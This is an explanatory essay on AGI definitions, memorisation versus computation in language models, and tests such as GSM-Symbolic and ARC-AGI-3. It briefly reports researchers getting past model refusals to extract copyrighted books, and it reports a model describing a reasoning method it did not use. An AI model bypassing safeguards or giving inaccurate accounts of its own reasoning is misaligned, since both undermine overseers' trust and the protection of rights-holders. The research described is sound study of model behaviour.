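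A threshold for AGI could still be meaningful. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces jaggedness to particular missing abilities, such as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own performance that lets a person notice a mistake and recover. If that is right, a definition of AGI could include those abilities among its requirements.

Human ability is uneven too. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in our heads, which is easy for a computer. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks set by our surroundings and culture. We rarely notice this because we judge how hard a task is by how hard it is for us.

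That ruler is reasonable for judging a colleague, whose mistakes we need to anticipate, but it is hard to defend as a measure of intelligence in general. Dhar and colleagues' proposal to measure generality instead of intelligence has the same problem. They point out that, of two models with the same average score, one may fail at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest, and they count the second as more general. This requires ranking tasks by difficulty, which they tie to the resources needed to solve them. Those resources may be very different for a brain and a neural network.

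### General over which tasks?

Majumdar makes the most formal case against a single threshold. The central requirement in the paper's definition of AGI is breadth:

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn at random from $\mu$, a distribution that sets how often each kind of task comes up. $\Pi$ is agent $A$'s score on the task with a budget $B$ of time, memory and other resources. The agent is broad enough if its chance of reaching the pass mark $\theta$ is at least $1-\delta$. Eight other requirements include learning during a task, coping with small changes, using tools and estimating accurately how likely its answers are to be right.

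The main result is that the same agent can be AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. The claim "this system is AGI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, and Majumdar says that forecasting a date for AGI without specifying them is a category error.

The choice of tasks can change whether an agent passes. Suppose an agent needs an overall success rate of 90%, and it succeeds at 98% of the jobs it can finish in one sitting but only 40% of those that require remembering things for weeks. If the long jobs make up 5% of the work, it succeeds about 95% of the time and passes. If they make up 40%, it succeeds about 75% of the time and fails.

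But the theorem depends on allowing any distribution of tasks. The proof uses one distribution containing only a task the agent does well and another containing only a task it does badly. Nobody would call success at one task general. If only varied collections of tasks count, the proof no longer works, and we have to test whether a particular system passes on some collections and fails on others.

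A second theorem has a similar weakness. Majumdar writes that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from qualifying as AGI, but the proof needs a change larger than the permitted failure rate. If that rate is 5%, more than 5% of the work would have to shift to a task the agent can't do.

Majumdar also applies Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, to argue that no program can always tell from an agent's code whether it is AGI. But we can still estimate a particular system's success rate by giving it a few thousand tasks, and we judge people by their performance too.

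The same reasoning implies that humans lack general intelligence. Everyone fails at something, so if we chose a distribution made up entirely of sums too long to do in one's head, nobody would pass. Majumdar accepts this and says that humans don't satisfy any formal notion of generality. But a definition under which no one has ever been generally intelligent arguably describes something else, since people were the original example of general intelligence.

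A more modest conclusion survives, which is that "AGI" is a relative term. "Poisonous" is relative too, since chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to us, and toxicologists deal with this by saying which animal they mean. People who claim that AGI has arrived can likewise say which tasks they mean. In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues chose almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, although they left open how much each task should count.

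### Vague words and practical thresholds

Nobody can say exactly where AGI begins, but that is a weak reason to reject the term, as some people do. No exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't, yet some men are clearly bald. Chen and colleagues rely on this point when they say that we can recognise general intelligence without a precise threshold.

Unlike baldness, which depends mainly on how much hair someone has, AGI depends on many abilities. A closer comparison is whether chess is a sport. Chess has fierce competition and world rankings but almost no physical exertion, and watching more of it won't settle whether it is a sport. A model that excels at mathematics but can't retain a new fact for a week is a similarly unclear case of AGI. A model that matched people at everything would clearly be AGI, however vague the term is.

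Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to measuring intelligence at all. Drawing on the psychologist Joel Michell, he argues that test scores put people in order without measuring an amount of anything, so an IQ of 140 isn't twice an IQ of 70. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, likewise, diamond is one step above corundum but about four times as hard. His argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend a straight line on a chart of "intelligence". It doesn't rule out thresholds, because a watchmaker can still require a crystal harder than quartz. A threshold needs only an agreed ranking, but that is difficult to get when one model is better at code and another at vision.

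Contracts, laws and forecasts need a cutoff even where no natural one exists. Many countries set the voting age at 18, although people mature gradually. OpenAI and Microsoft needed a cutoff for their contract, and tried basing it on profits before turning to a panel of experts. A forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 can't be right or wrong until someone specifies what would count as AGI.

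The line doesn't have to be AGI, however. Kearns quotes Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on models with "high impact capabilities", as judged by technical tools including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. This rule is crude, but a regulator can apply it without deciding whether the model is intelligent. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised for a month needs a different line, just as countries often set different ages for driving and voting.

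## Do the models retrieve stored text or compute answers?

Researchers can study how a model arrives at its answers without agreeing on a definition of AGI. The view that language models have only memory is a factual claim about this process. The earlier arithmetic about lookup tables refuted only the crudest version of that claim, because a model too small to store every possible prompt could still have stored a vast amount of text. Researchers have measured how much text models can recite and how much they can store, and have traced a few answers through the network step by step.

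### What the models can recite

To look for memorised text, researchers usually give a model the start of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this with 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens along each book, ten characters at a time. At each stop they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

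$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the book's actual token at position $t$. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, then measured the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one extracted passage.

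By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, which it could regenerate in full, almost without error, from the first few words. It had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%. Llama had memorised less than 1% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, and for most of the 200 books the share was under 2%. When the researchers picked passages at random from the whole of Books3, Llama could reproduce only about 0.6% of them.

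The commercial models of 2025 could recite books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used a stricter measure, the share of a book's words that a model reproduced in order, in nearly exact runs of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. To get the Claude and GPT figures, the researchers first overcame the models' refusals. GPT-4.1 refused again after the first chapter, so its low score may reflect its safeguards more than its memory. Most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book, even though the team mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised.

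Reciting a passage doesn't always prove that a model stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model may complete a sum correctly without ever having seen it, and some prose is nearly as predictable. To account for this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, also tested a model on text it can't have seen. They used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after. When the model had to produce ten tokens, it got 7.5% of the old passages exactly right and about 1.8% of the new ones, so predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent recall. With 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes the longer test much stronger evidence that the model stored the text.

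The same comparison also found memorised text that no user would see. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the researchers set the threshold at the highest probability Llama gave to any passage of a later book by the same author, after removing quotations that might have been in its training data. About 68% of the novel exceeded that threshold, but only about 12% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. At the threshold, the chance of producing an exact passage was around one in $10^{21}$. This still means that the model gave the correct token an average probability of about 38%, fifty times in a row, which it wouldn't do for an unfamiliar author's prose.

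*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences, and warns that the figure depends on the model, the data and the method.

A model's ability to recite a novel has little bearing on whether it is intelligent, but recall matters more when it can supply the answers to a test of problem-solving. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of repairing software, after finding that leading models could reproduce the official repairs nearly word for word.

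### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small networks on 64-token sequences. They drew every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so no rule connects one token to the next, and a network can predict the tokens only by memorising them.

A random choice among 2,048 tokens carries 11 bits of information, because $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. A whole sequence carries $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. Suppose that after training, the network gives each correct token a probability of one half. Somebody who had the network could then write the sequence down in 64 bits, one per token, so the network must be supplying the other 640. For a whole dataset $X$ and a trained network $\hat\theta$, the quantity is

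$$\text{bits memorised} = H(X) - H(X \mid \hat\theta)$$

where $H(X)$ is the information in the data and $H(X \mid \hat\theta)$ is what remains to be written down once the network is available.

Morris and colleagues gave each network larger and larger datasets. The number of bits memorised rose, then levelled off. A network with 6.9 million parameters (another word for weights) stopped at about 25 million bits. Across all sizes, the limit was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter at twice the precision raised the limit only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8.

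For a model with a trillion parameters, this gives

$$10^{12} \times 3.6 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits} \approx 450 \text{ GB}$$

Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about four characters each, take up some 60 terabytes, so the model could hold less than 1% of the raw text. It could hold more in compressed form. English is very repetitive, and a good compressor can get it down to about one bit per character, which would reduce the text to 7.5 terabytes and let the model hold 6% of it. The true share would be lower, because a compressor that good needs a lot of information about English, which would also take up space in the weights.

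The networks in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a trillion is a big extrapolation. Other experiments have produced lower figures:

| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity at a trillion parameters | Share of 7.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 450 GB | 6% |
| Facts seen 1,000 times in training | 2 | 250 GB | 3.3% |
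| Facts seen 100 times in training | 1 | 125 GB | 1.7% |
| Random labels | about 0.8 | 100 GB | 1.3% |
| Data without statistical structure | 0.5–1 | 62–125 GB | 0.8–1.7% |

The two rows on facts come from work that *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reviews. The last two rows come from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026). The estimates differ by a factor of seven, but under any of them a model of this size could store only a small fraction of its training text.

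Even a small fraction of 15 trillion tokens is a lot of text. A novel of 500,000 characters compresses to about 60 kilobytes at one bit per character, so 450 gigabytes would hold around seven million novels. Critics are probably right that a model has memorised more than any person could ever read.

But capacity alone doesn't explain which text a model stores. By the same arithmetic, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 31 gigabytes, and all of Books3 would compress to about 12, yet the model could reproduce fewer than one in a hundred of the collection's passages. The most likely reason is repetition. People have quoted and copied *Harry Potter* all over the internet, so its sentences appear many times in the training data, while an obscure novel may appear only once. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text with the duplicates removed, the share of passages they could extract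 fell as the dataset grew, until it was nearly the same as for text the networks had never seen.

Those experiments also suggest why a model would learn anything beyond its training text. A network with room for the whole dataset tended to memorise it and did badly on new text. Once the dataset exceeded the network's capacity, the network began to predict new text better. One explanation is that a network that can't store every item separately has to store what the items have in common. This fits Yetman's argument about compression, but it doesn't show that a network will find proper rules rather than a rougher shortcut.

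### Following a sum through the network

Any modern model could have memorised every sum of two whole numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such sums, and at 3.6 bits per parameter a network could store all the answers in about 21,000 parameters. Capacity alone therefore doesn't show whether a model recalls the sum of 36 and 59 or computes it, and researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out.

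Researchers began with tiny networks trained on a single task. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. The next year Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned a kind of addition in which the total restarts from zero on reaching a fixed number, as on a clock face. The network first memorised its training sums, then developed a method based on sines and cosines that also worked on sums outside its training data. These studies showed that training a network to predict can produce a real method, but a network trained only on sums has little else to learn.

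In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model from "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features affected which others, then checked their findings by turning features up or down in the original model.

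For 36 + 59, they found two processes running side by side:

1. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers, one near 36 and the other near 60.
2. Together they activate a feature for sums of about that size, which favours answers near 92.
3. Meanwhile, other features respond to the final digits, 6 and 9.
4. These activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which favours answers ending in 5.
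5. The two results combine. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Step 4 is recall, because the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as schoolchildren do. But that table has only 100 entries, and the model combines it with an estimate to answer sums it doesn't need to have stored.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The tracing showed no such procedure. Haiku had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned separately how to do it, so a model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of whether it retrieves or computes its answers.

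The 6-and-9 feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one case, the model had to supply the year for a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as it should if the model was adding rather than recalling a memorised citation. The 6-and-9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.

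Haiku could also combine two facts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. If Haiku had only been recalling a stored sentence linking Dallas to Austin, this change wouldn't have affected its answer. But the researchers also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

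Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. Even in those examples, they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The results prove that a commercial language model sometimes computes its answers, but they can't establish how often.

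### Which documents shape an answer

Another approach is to ask which training documents an answer depends on. If a model retrieves its answers, each one should depend heavily on a few documents that contain it. If the model has learned a method, its answers should depend on documents that demonstrate the method, and these should be much the same for every question of that type.

The direct test would be to remove a document, train the model again and see what changed, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Researchers estimate the effect instead with influence functions:

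$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error, $\nabla L(z)$ is how the error on document $z$ changes with each weight, and $\nabla L(q)$ is the same for the answer $q$. The score is high when the weight changes that would help the model predict the document would also help it produce the answer. $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how sensitive the overall training error is to each change.

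Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones for each model. Then they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

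| | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 55% | 7.4% |
| Larger model | 30% | 0% |

The larger model was asked more obscure factual questions, such as the year in which Yale's Beinecke Library opened, which may explain its lower figure. For mathematics, the answers to many of the intermediate steps appeared in the 5 million documents, but they rarely ranked as influential. Material on how to solve the problem did rank highly. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents often included a formula or code for calculating slopes. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed.

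Ruis and colleagues looked at only a small sample of the training data, and they acknowledge that the answers might have come from rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely for sums as simple as $(7 - 4) \times 7$, and it would be odd for a model to depend on rare documents for those. They also say that models can retrieve answers that appear often enough in the training data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) later carried out the direct test in *Under the Influence*, using networks small enough to train twice. They removed every example of a particular grammatical pattern or fact, trained a second network without it, and checked whether influence functions would have picked out the missing examples. The examples with high scores were relevant on average, but many didn't contain the pattern or fact. They also cite earlier work in which an ordinary keyword search was better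 than an influence method at finding documents that state a fact. An answer's absence from the top 500 is therefore weaker evidence against retrieval than it seemed in 2024. The contrast between facts and mathematics is harder to dismiss, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both, though the method could be less reliable for one than for the other.

Removal experiments point in a similar direction, with some exceptions. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study by Misra and Mahowald, who removed all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training set. The networks still learned that such phrases are acceptable, apparently from related constructions. Other researchers found that networks were much worse at learning facts when the names of the people and places involved were removed or disguised. This makes sense, since the rules of English can't be used to work out a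 fact such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. But in an experiment with invented words, networks failed to apply a grammatical rule that they had seen only indirectly, so they don't always generalise even in grammar.

### Is it only a collection of rules of thumb?

A critic can accept these findings and still object that what the models have learned is barely a method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) make the best case for this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied how four openly available models, including Llama 3, did short sums such as 226 − 68. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the models' success. Each tended to respond to a simple pattern. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and gave a small boost to every number in that range. Others responded to a particular final digit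 or to the size of one of the numbers. No single unit did the subtraction, and the models reached the right answer, 158, because many units boosted it.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics", rather than memorised sums or a proper algorithm. Critics might well cite this as support, since a collection of shallow rules is roughly what they suspected.

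Other researchers have found more orderly methods in the same kind of model. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes models that represent a number by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, found a single group of units in Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers in this form, and described it in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. To add 6 and 8, the group works out separately that the answer is even, that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and that it ends in 4. The largest circle narrows down the answer's size, so only 14 fits.

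The model uses the same units for the calendar. When asked which month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The researchers could change the month it gave by altering the sum, but only by pushing the model's internal activity far beyond its natural level. They also admit that their account is incomplete.

These findings can be reconciled, because a unit that responds to answers ending in 5 is a crude rule of thumb by itself but can also be one part of a sound procedure. Haiku's answer is guaranteed to be right if its estimate is off by no more than four and the last digit is correct. If the estimate is off by more than that, the answer could be wrong by ten. Someone might call this an algorithm or a bag of heuristics, depending partly on whether they are describing the whole procedure or its parts.

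The objection does have force when it comes to the range of numbers a model can add. A child who has learned to add in columns can add numbers of any length, given enough paper. Nikankin and colleagues tested numbers up to about 1,000, and no mechanism that they or Goodfire found would add two thirty-digit numbers in a single step. A model that writes out its working can overcome this limit by adding one column at a time, which requires only single-digit sums and a carried 1. But it also has to recognise that a problem calls for this procedure and complete it without a mistake. Studies of single steps can't measure how reliably it does that.

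We also can't learn much from them about harder reasoning. The circuits that researchers have mapped in detail handle sums, short factual questions and similar tasks, in models from 2024 or earlier. A recent model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens on the way to a proof. It probably uses some of the machinery found in Haiku, but proving a theorem is much more complex than adding 36 and 59.

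### How recall and computation combine

The tracing work supports the view that language models often use recall and computation together in the same answer, not just separately for tasks like reciting poems and doing sums. Haiku looked up 6 + 9 in order to add 36 and 59, and it needed two stored facts to connect Dallas to Austin.

In the best example of this, Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain under her right ribs, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the symptoms had activated features for it, which had activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which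 would fit a gallbladder problem. The model learned about these illnesses from its training text, much as a doctor learns about them in medical school, but choosing between them for this patient took a small inference.

How much a model retrieves and how much it computes depends on the task. Reciting *Harry Potter* is almost all recall, and so is giving the year a library opened, because there is no other way to know it. Adding two-digit numbers takes a small memorised table and some combining. Multiplying two random thirty-digit numbers can't rely on a stored answer, since there are around $10^{60}$ such pairs. The balance also depends on what the model has read. A model asked for $2^{100}$ may well have seen all 31 digits, as the number is famous among programmers, but it would probably have to do some computation to find $2^{100} + 7{,}391$.

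The hard cases are in between, where a problem looks new but may resemble something in the training data. Researchers usually have to judge these cases by changing the problem and seeing how the model responds.

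## Can the models solve problems unlike their training data?

Problems can be more or less unfamiliar. If a school question about how many apples Tom buys is changed so that Tom becomes Aisha and 7 apples become 9, only the wording is new. If the question needs the usual kinds of step in an order no textbook uses, the combination of steps is new. If the pupil has to count in a system that has no digit 9, the rules are new. Sometimes no known method works, so the pupil needs a new idea.

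A model that only recalls its training data should fail at nearly all of these, while one that interpolates between stored patterns should handle many new combinations but eventually have difficulty.

### New wording

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 problems from a standard collection of school word problems and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The resulting 5,000 problems needed the same reasoning as the originals. Most of the models they tested did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. New numbers should make little difference to a system that has learned the method.

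Some of the falls were tiny, though. GPT-4o's score fell from 95.2% to 94.9%. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that chance explains much of the variation between versions of the test. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each problem right, its score on 100 problems will typically differ from 90 by about $\sqrt{100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 3$ points.

Irrelevant details, like Mitchell's undersized kiwis, lowered scores far more. The worst-affected model lost about 65 points, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, lost 17.5. Some of this drop may come from a reasonable misreading. Every number in a school problem usually matters, so a pupil might subtract the small kiwis, assuming the teacher mentioned them for a reason.

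In Mind Matters' *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent*, the economist Gary Smith describes a failure that is harder to excuse. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors. You pick a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In January 2025 Smith gave OpenAI's o1 a version with only two doors. You pick door 1 and the host shows you a goat behind door 2, so the car must be behind door 1 and switching can't win. The model answered that switching wins with probability 2/3, and its explanation mentioned a door 3 that didn't exist. It appears to have recited the answer to the three-door problem.

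### New combinations

Another Apple team, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, tested longer chains of familiar steps in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the solution longer but doesn't change the rules. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Reasoning models did well on medium-sized puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

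In a reply written with Claude and partly meant as a joke, Alex Lawsen objected that the largest puzzles needed more tokens than the models could write. At about ten tokens a move, a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take more than 300,000 tokens. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models lost marks for not solving them. Both points are good, but the models also failed with ten disks, which need only about 10,000 tokens.

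Small slips explain more of the failure. If a model knows the method but makes a mistake once in every thousand moves, its chance of completing the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks is $0.999^{1023}$, or about 36%. Most people would do worse, and anyone who could program would write a few lines of code instead. Lawsen found that models could also write such code.

But slips don't explain why, in the paper's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi yet went wrong within about five moves on a river crossing that takes only 11. Many programming courses include the Tower of Hanoi, while larger river crossings are rare online. In early 2025, then, a puzzle's familiarity seems to have mattered more than its length.

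### New rules

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues had tested rule changes two years earlier, in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They gave GPT-4 and other models 11 kinds of task, each in its normal form and with one assumption changed. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. The last digits, 7 and 2, add up to nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. A memorised table of ordinary single-digit sums, like the one researchers later found in Haiku, would give 9 as the last digit instead of 0.

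The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the changed rule. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9, and the other tasks mostly showed the same pattern. The models usually still did better than chance, which they couldn't have done by recall alone. People are slower in base 9 too, but someone who understands carrying can get the right answer with enough time.

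One of the tasks exchanged the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess. Smith's article has a similar example by the computer scientist Abhijit Mahabal, who exchanged the squares and also had each piece move like the other. The result is ordinary chess with two pieces renamed. The o1 model described the change as a "fresh layer of complexity" and failed to identify it as the same game. Smith proposed noughts and crosses on a grid turned by 90 degrees, which also leaves the game unchanged, and received several hundred words on whether to turn it left or right.

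Newer models handle these examples better. In the comments on Andrew Gelman's *Retroactively Validated Hype*, a blog post about Smith's tests, one reader reports that GPT-5.2 with reasoning identified the renamed pieces immediately. Another found that the fast version of Gemini 3 failed badly, while the reasoning version identified the mistake. A third got the right answer about the rotated grid from Gemini 3 Pro. These are single attempts by blog readers, and both puzzles were already on the internet by then, where any model could have found them.

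Chollet's complaint that such improvements are often brittle patches applies here too. One of Gelman's commenters says that whenever somebody demonstrates a failure, companies produce masses of training data to teach the model to avoid it. Another replies that nobody can edit a network with billions of weights to correct one answer. A third adds that training on one problem always changes the answers to other problems unpredictably. Gelman expects engineers to look for a more general fix.

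We can find out who is right only by testing models on new examples. If a company taught its model only about Monty Hall with two doors, the model should still fail when the host opens a door at random or when the doors are made of glass. A tester can write such variations faster than a company can collect them, provided the variations stay private until the test is over.

Even a private test can fail to show whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems if its questions are too similar to public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by ARC Prize, says this probably happened with the organisation's earlier puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the ones that worked. After that, a supposedly new puzzle will closely resemble one the model has trained on. ARC Prize found a clue in the reasoning of Google's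 Gemini 3. The prompt contained only grids of numbers, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code that ARC puzzles use.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize therefore wanted a test in which the rules were new and nobody explained them. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a square. The player isn't told the goal or what each key does, and has to discover both by trying things.

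The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so the only useful background knowledge is what almost everyone has, such as knowing that objects keep existing and can block one another. They also made sure the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and have little in common with them.

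Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco, earning about $130 plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this standard. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Across all 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

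The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the median person who completed a level needed $h$ actions and the model needed $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If people needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, so blind trial and error scores close to zero. Later levels count for more, and a model can't score above 100% on any game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think as long as it likes between them.

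The best models scored below 1% when the test came out. Six months later one of them had nearly a perfect score:

| 2026 | Model and reasoning effort | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4, high | Standard | 0.2% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, none | Provider adapter | 96.7% |
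| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Provider adapter | 98.6% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, high | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

### What the two harnesses measure

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model gets the information it needs to play and can write notes to itself, but the harness discards its hidden reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work the game out afresh before each move, without the plans behind its earlier ones. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

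The provider adapter, which ARC Prize used for Astra's higher scores, does the same two things. Testing with it measures how well the model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers can't access this harness, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says it relies on documented features any developer can use. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

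The adapter seems the fairer of the two for comparing Astra with people. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and anyone who had to play from written notes alone would do worse. The adapter is also a general kind of memory with no hints about the games, unlike some harnesses that researchers built with particular games in mind. One such harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

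In the row with no reasoning effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. Part of the benefit probably came from having a better record of the game so far.

ARC Prize reports that, with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, which makes it harder to beat. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, the strongest models tend either not to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) found something similar with another system, which cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and typically needed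 about three-quarters as many actions as people on those.

In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools. For a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one to fight guards and another to predict patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is hard to describe as looking up an answer, because the rules of the game weren't written down anywhere Astra could have read them.

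There are still two reasons for caution. First, ARC Prize can keep its private games secret, but it can't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of invented games of the same general type, as it warned in its own paper. Outsiders can't check what Astra was trained on. Second, the score doesn't account for cost. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but the run that scored 98.6% cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game they tried.

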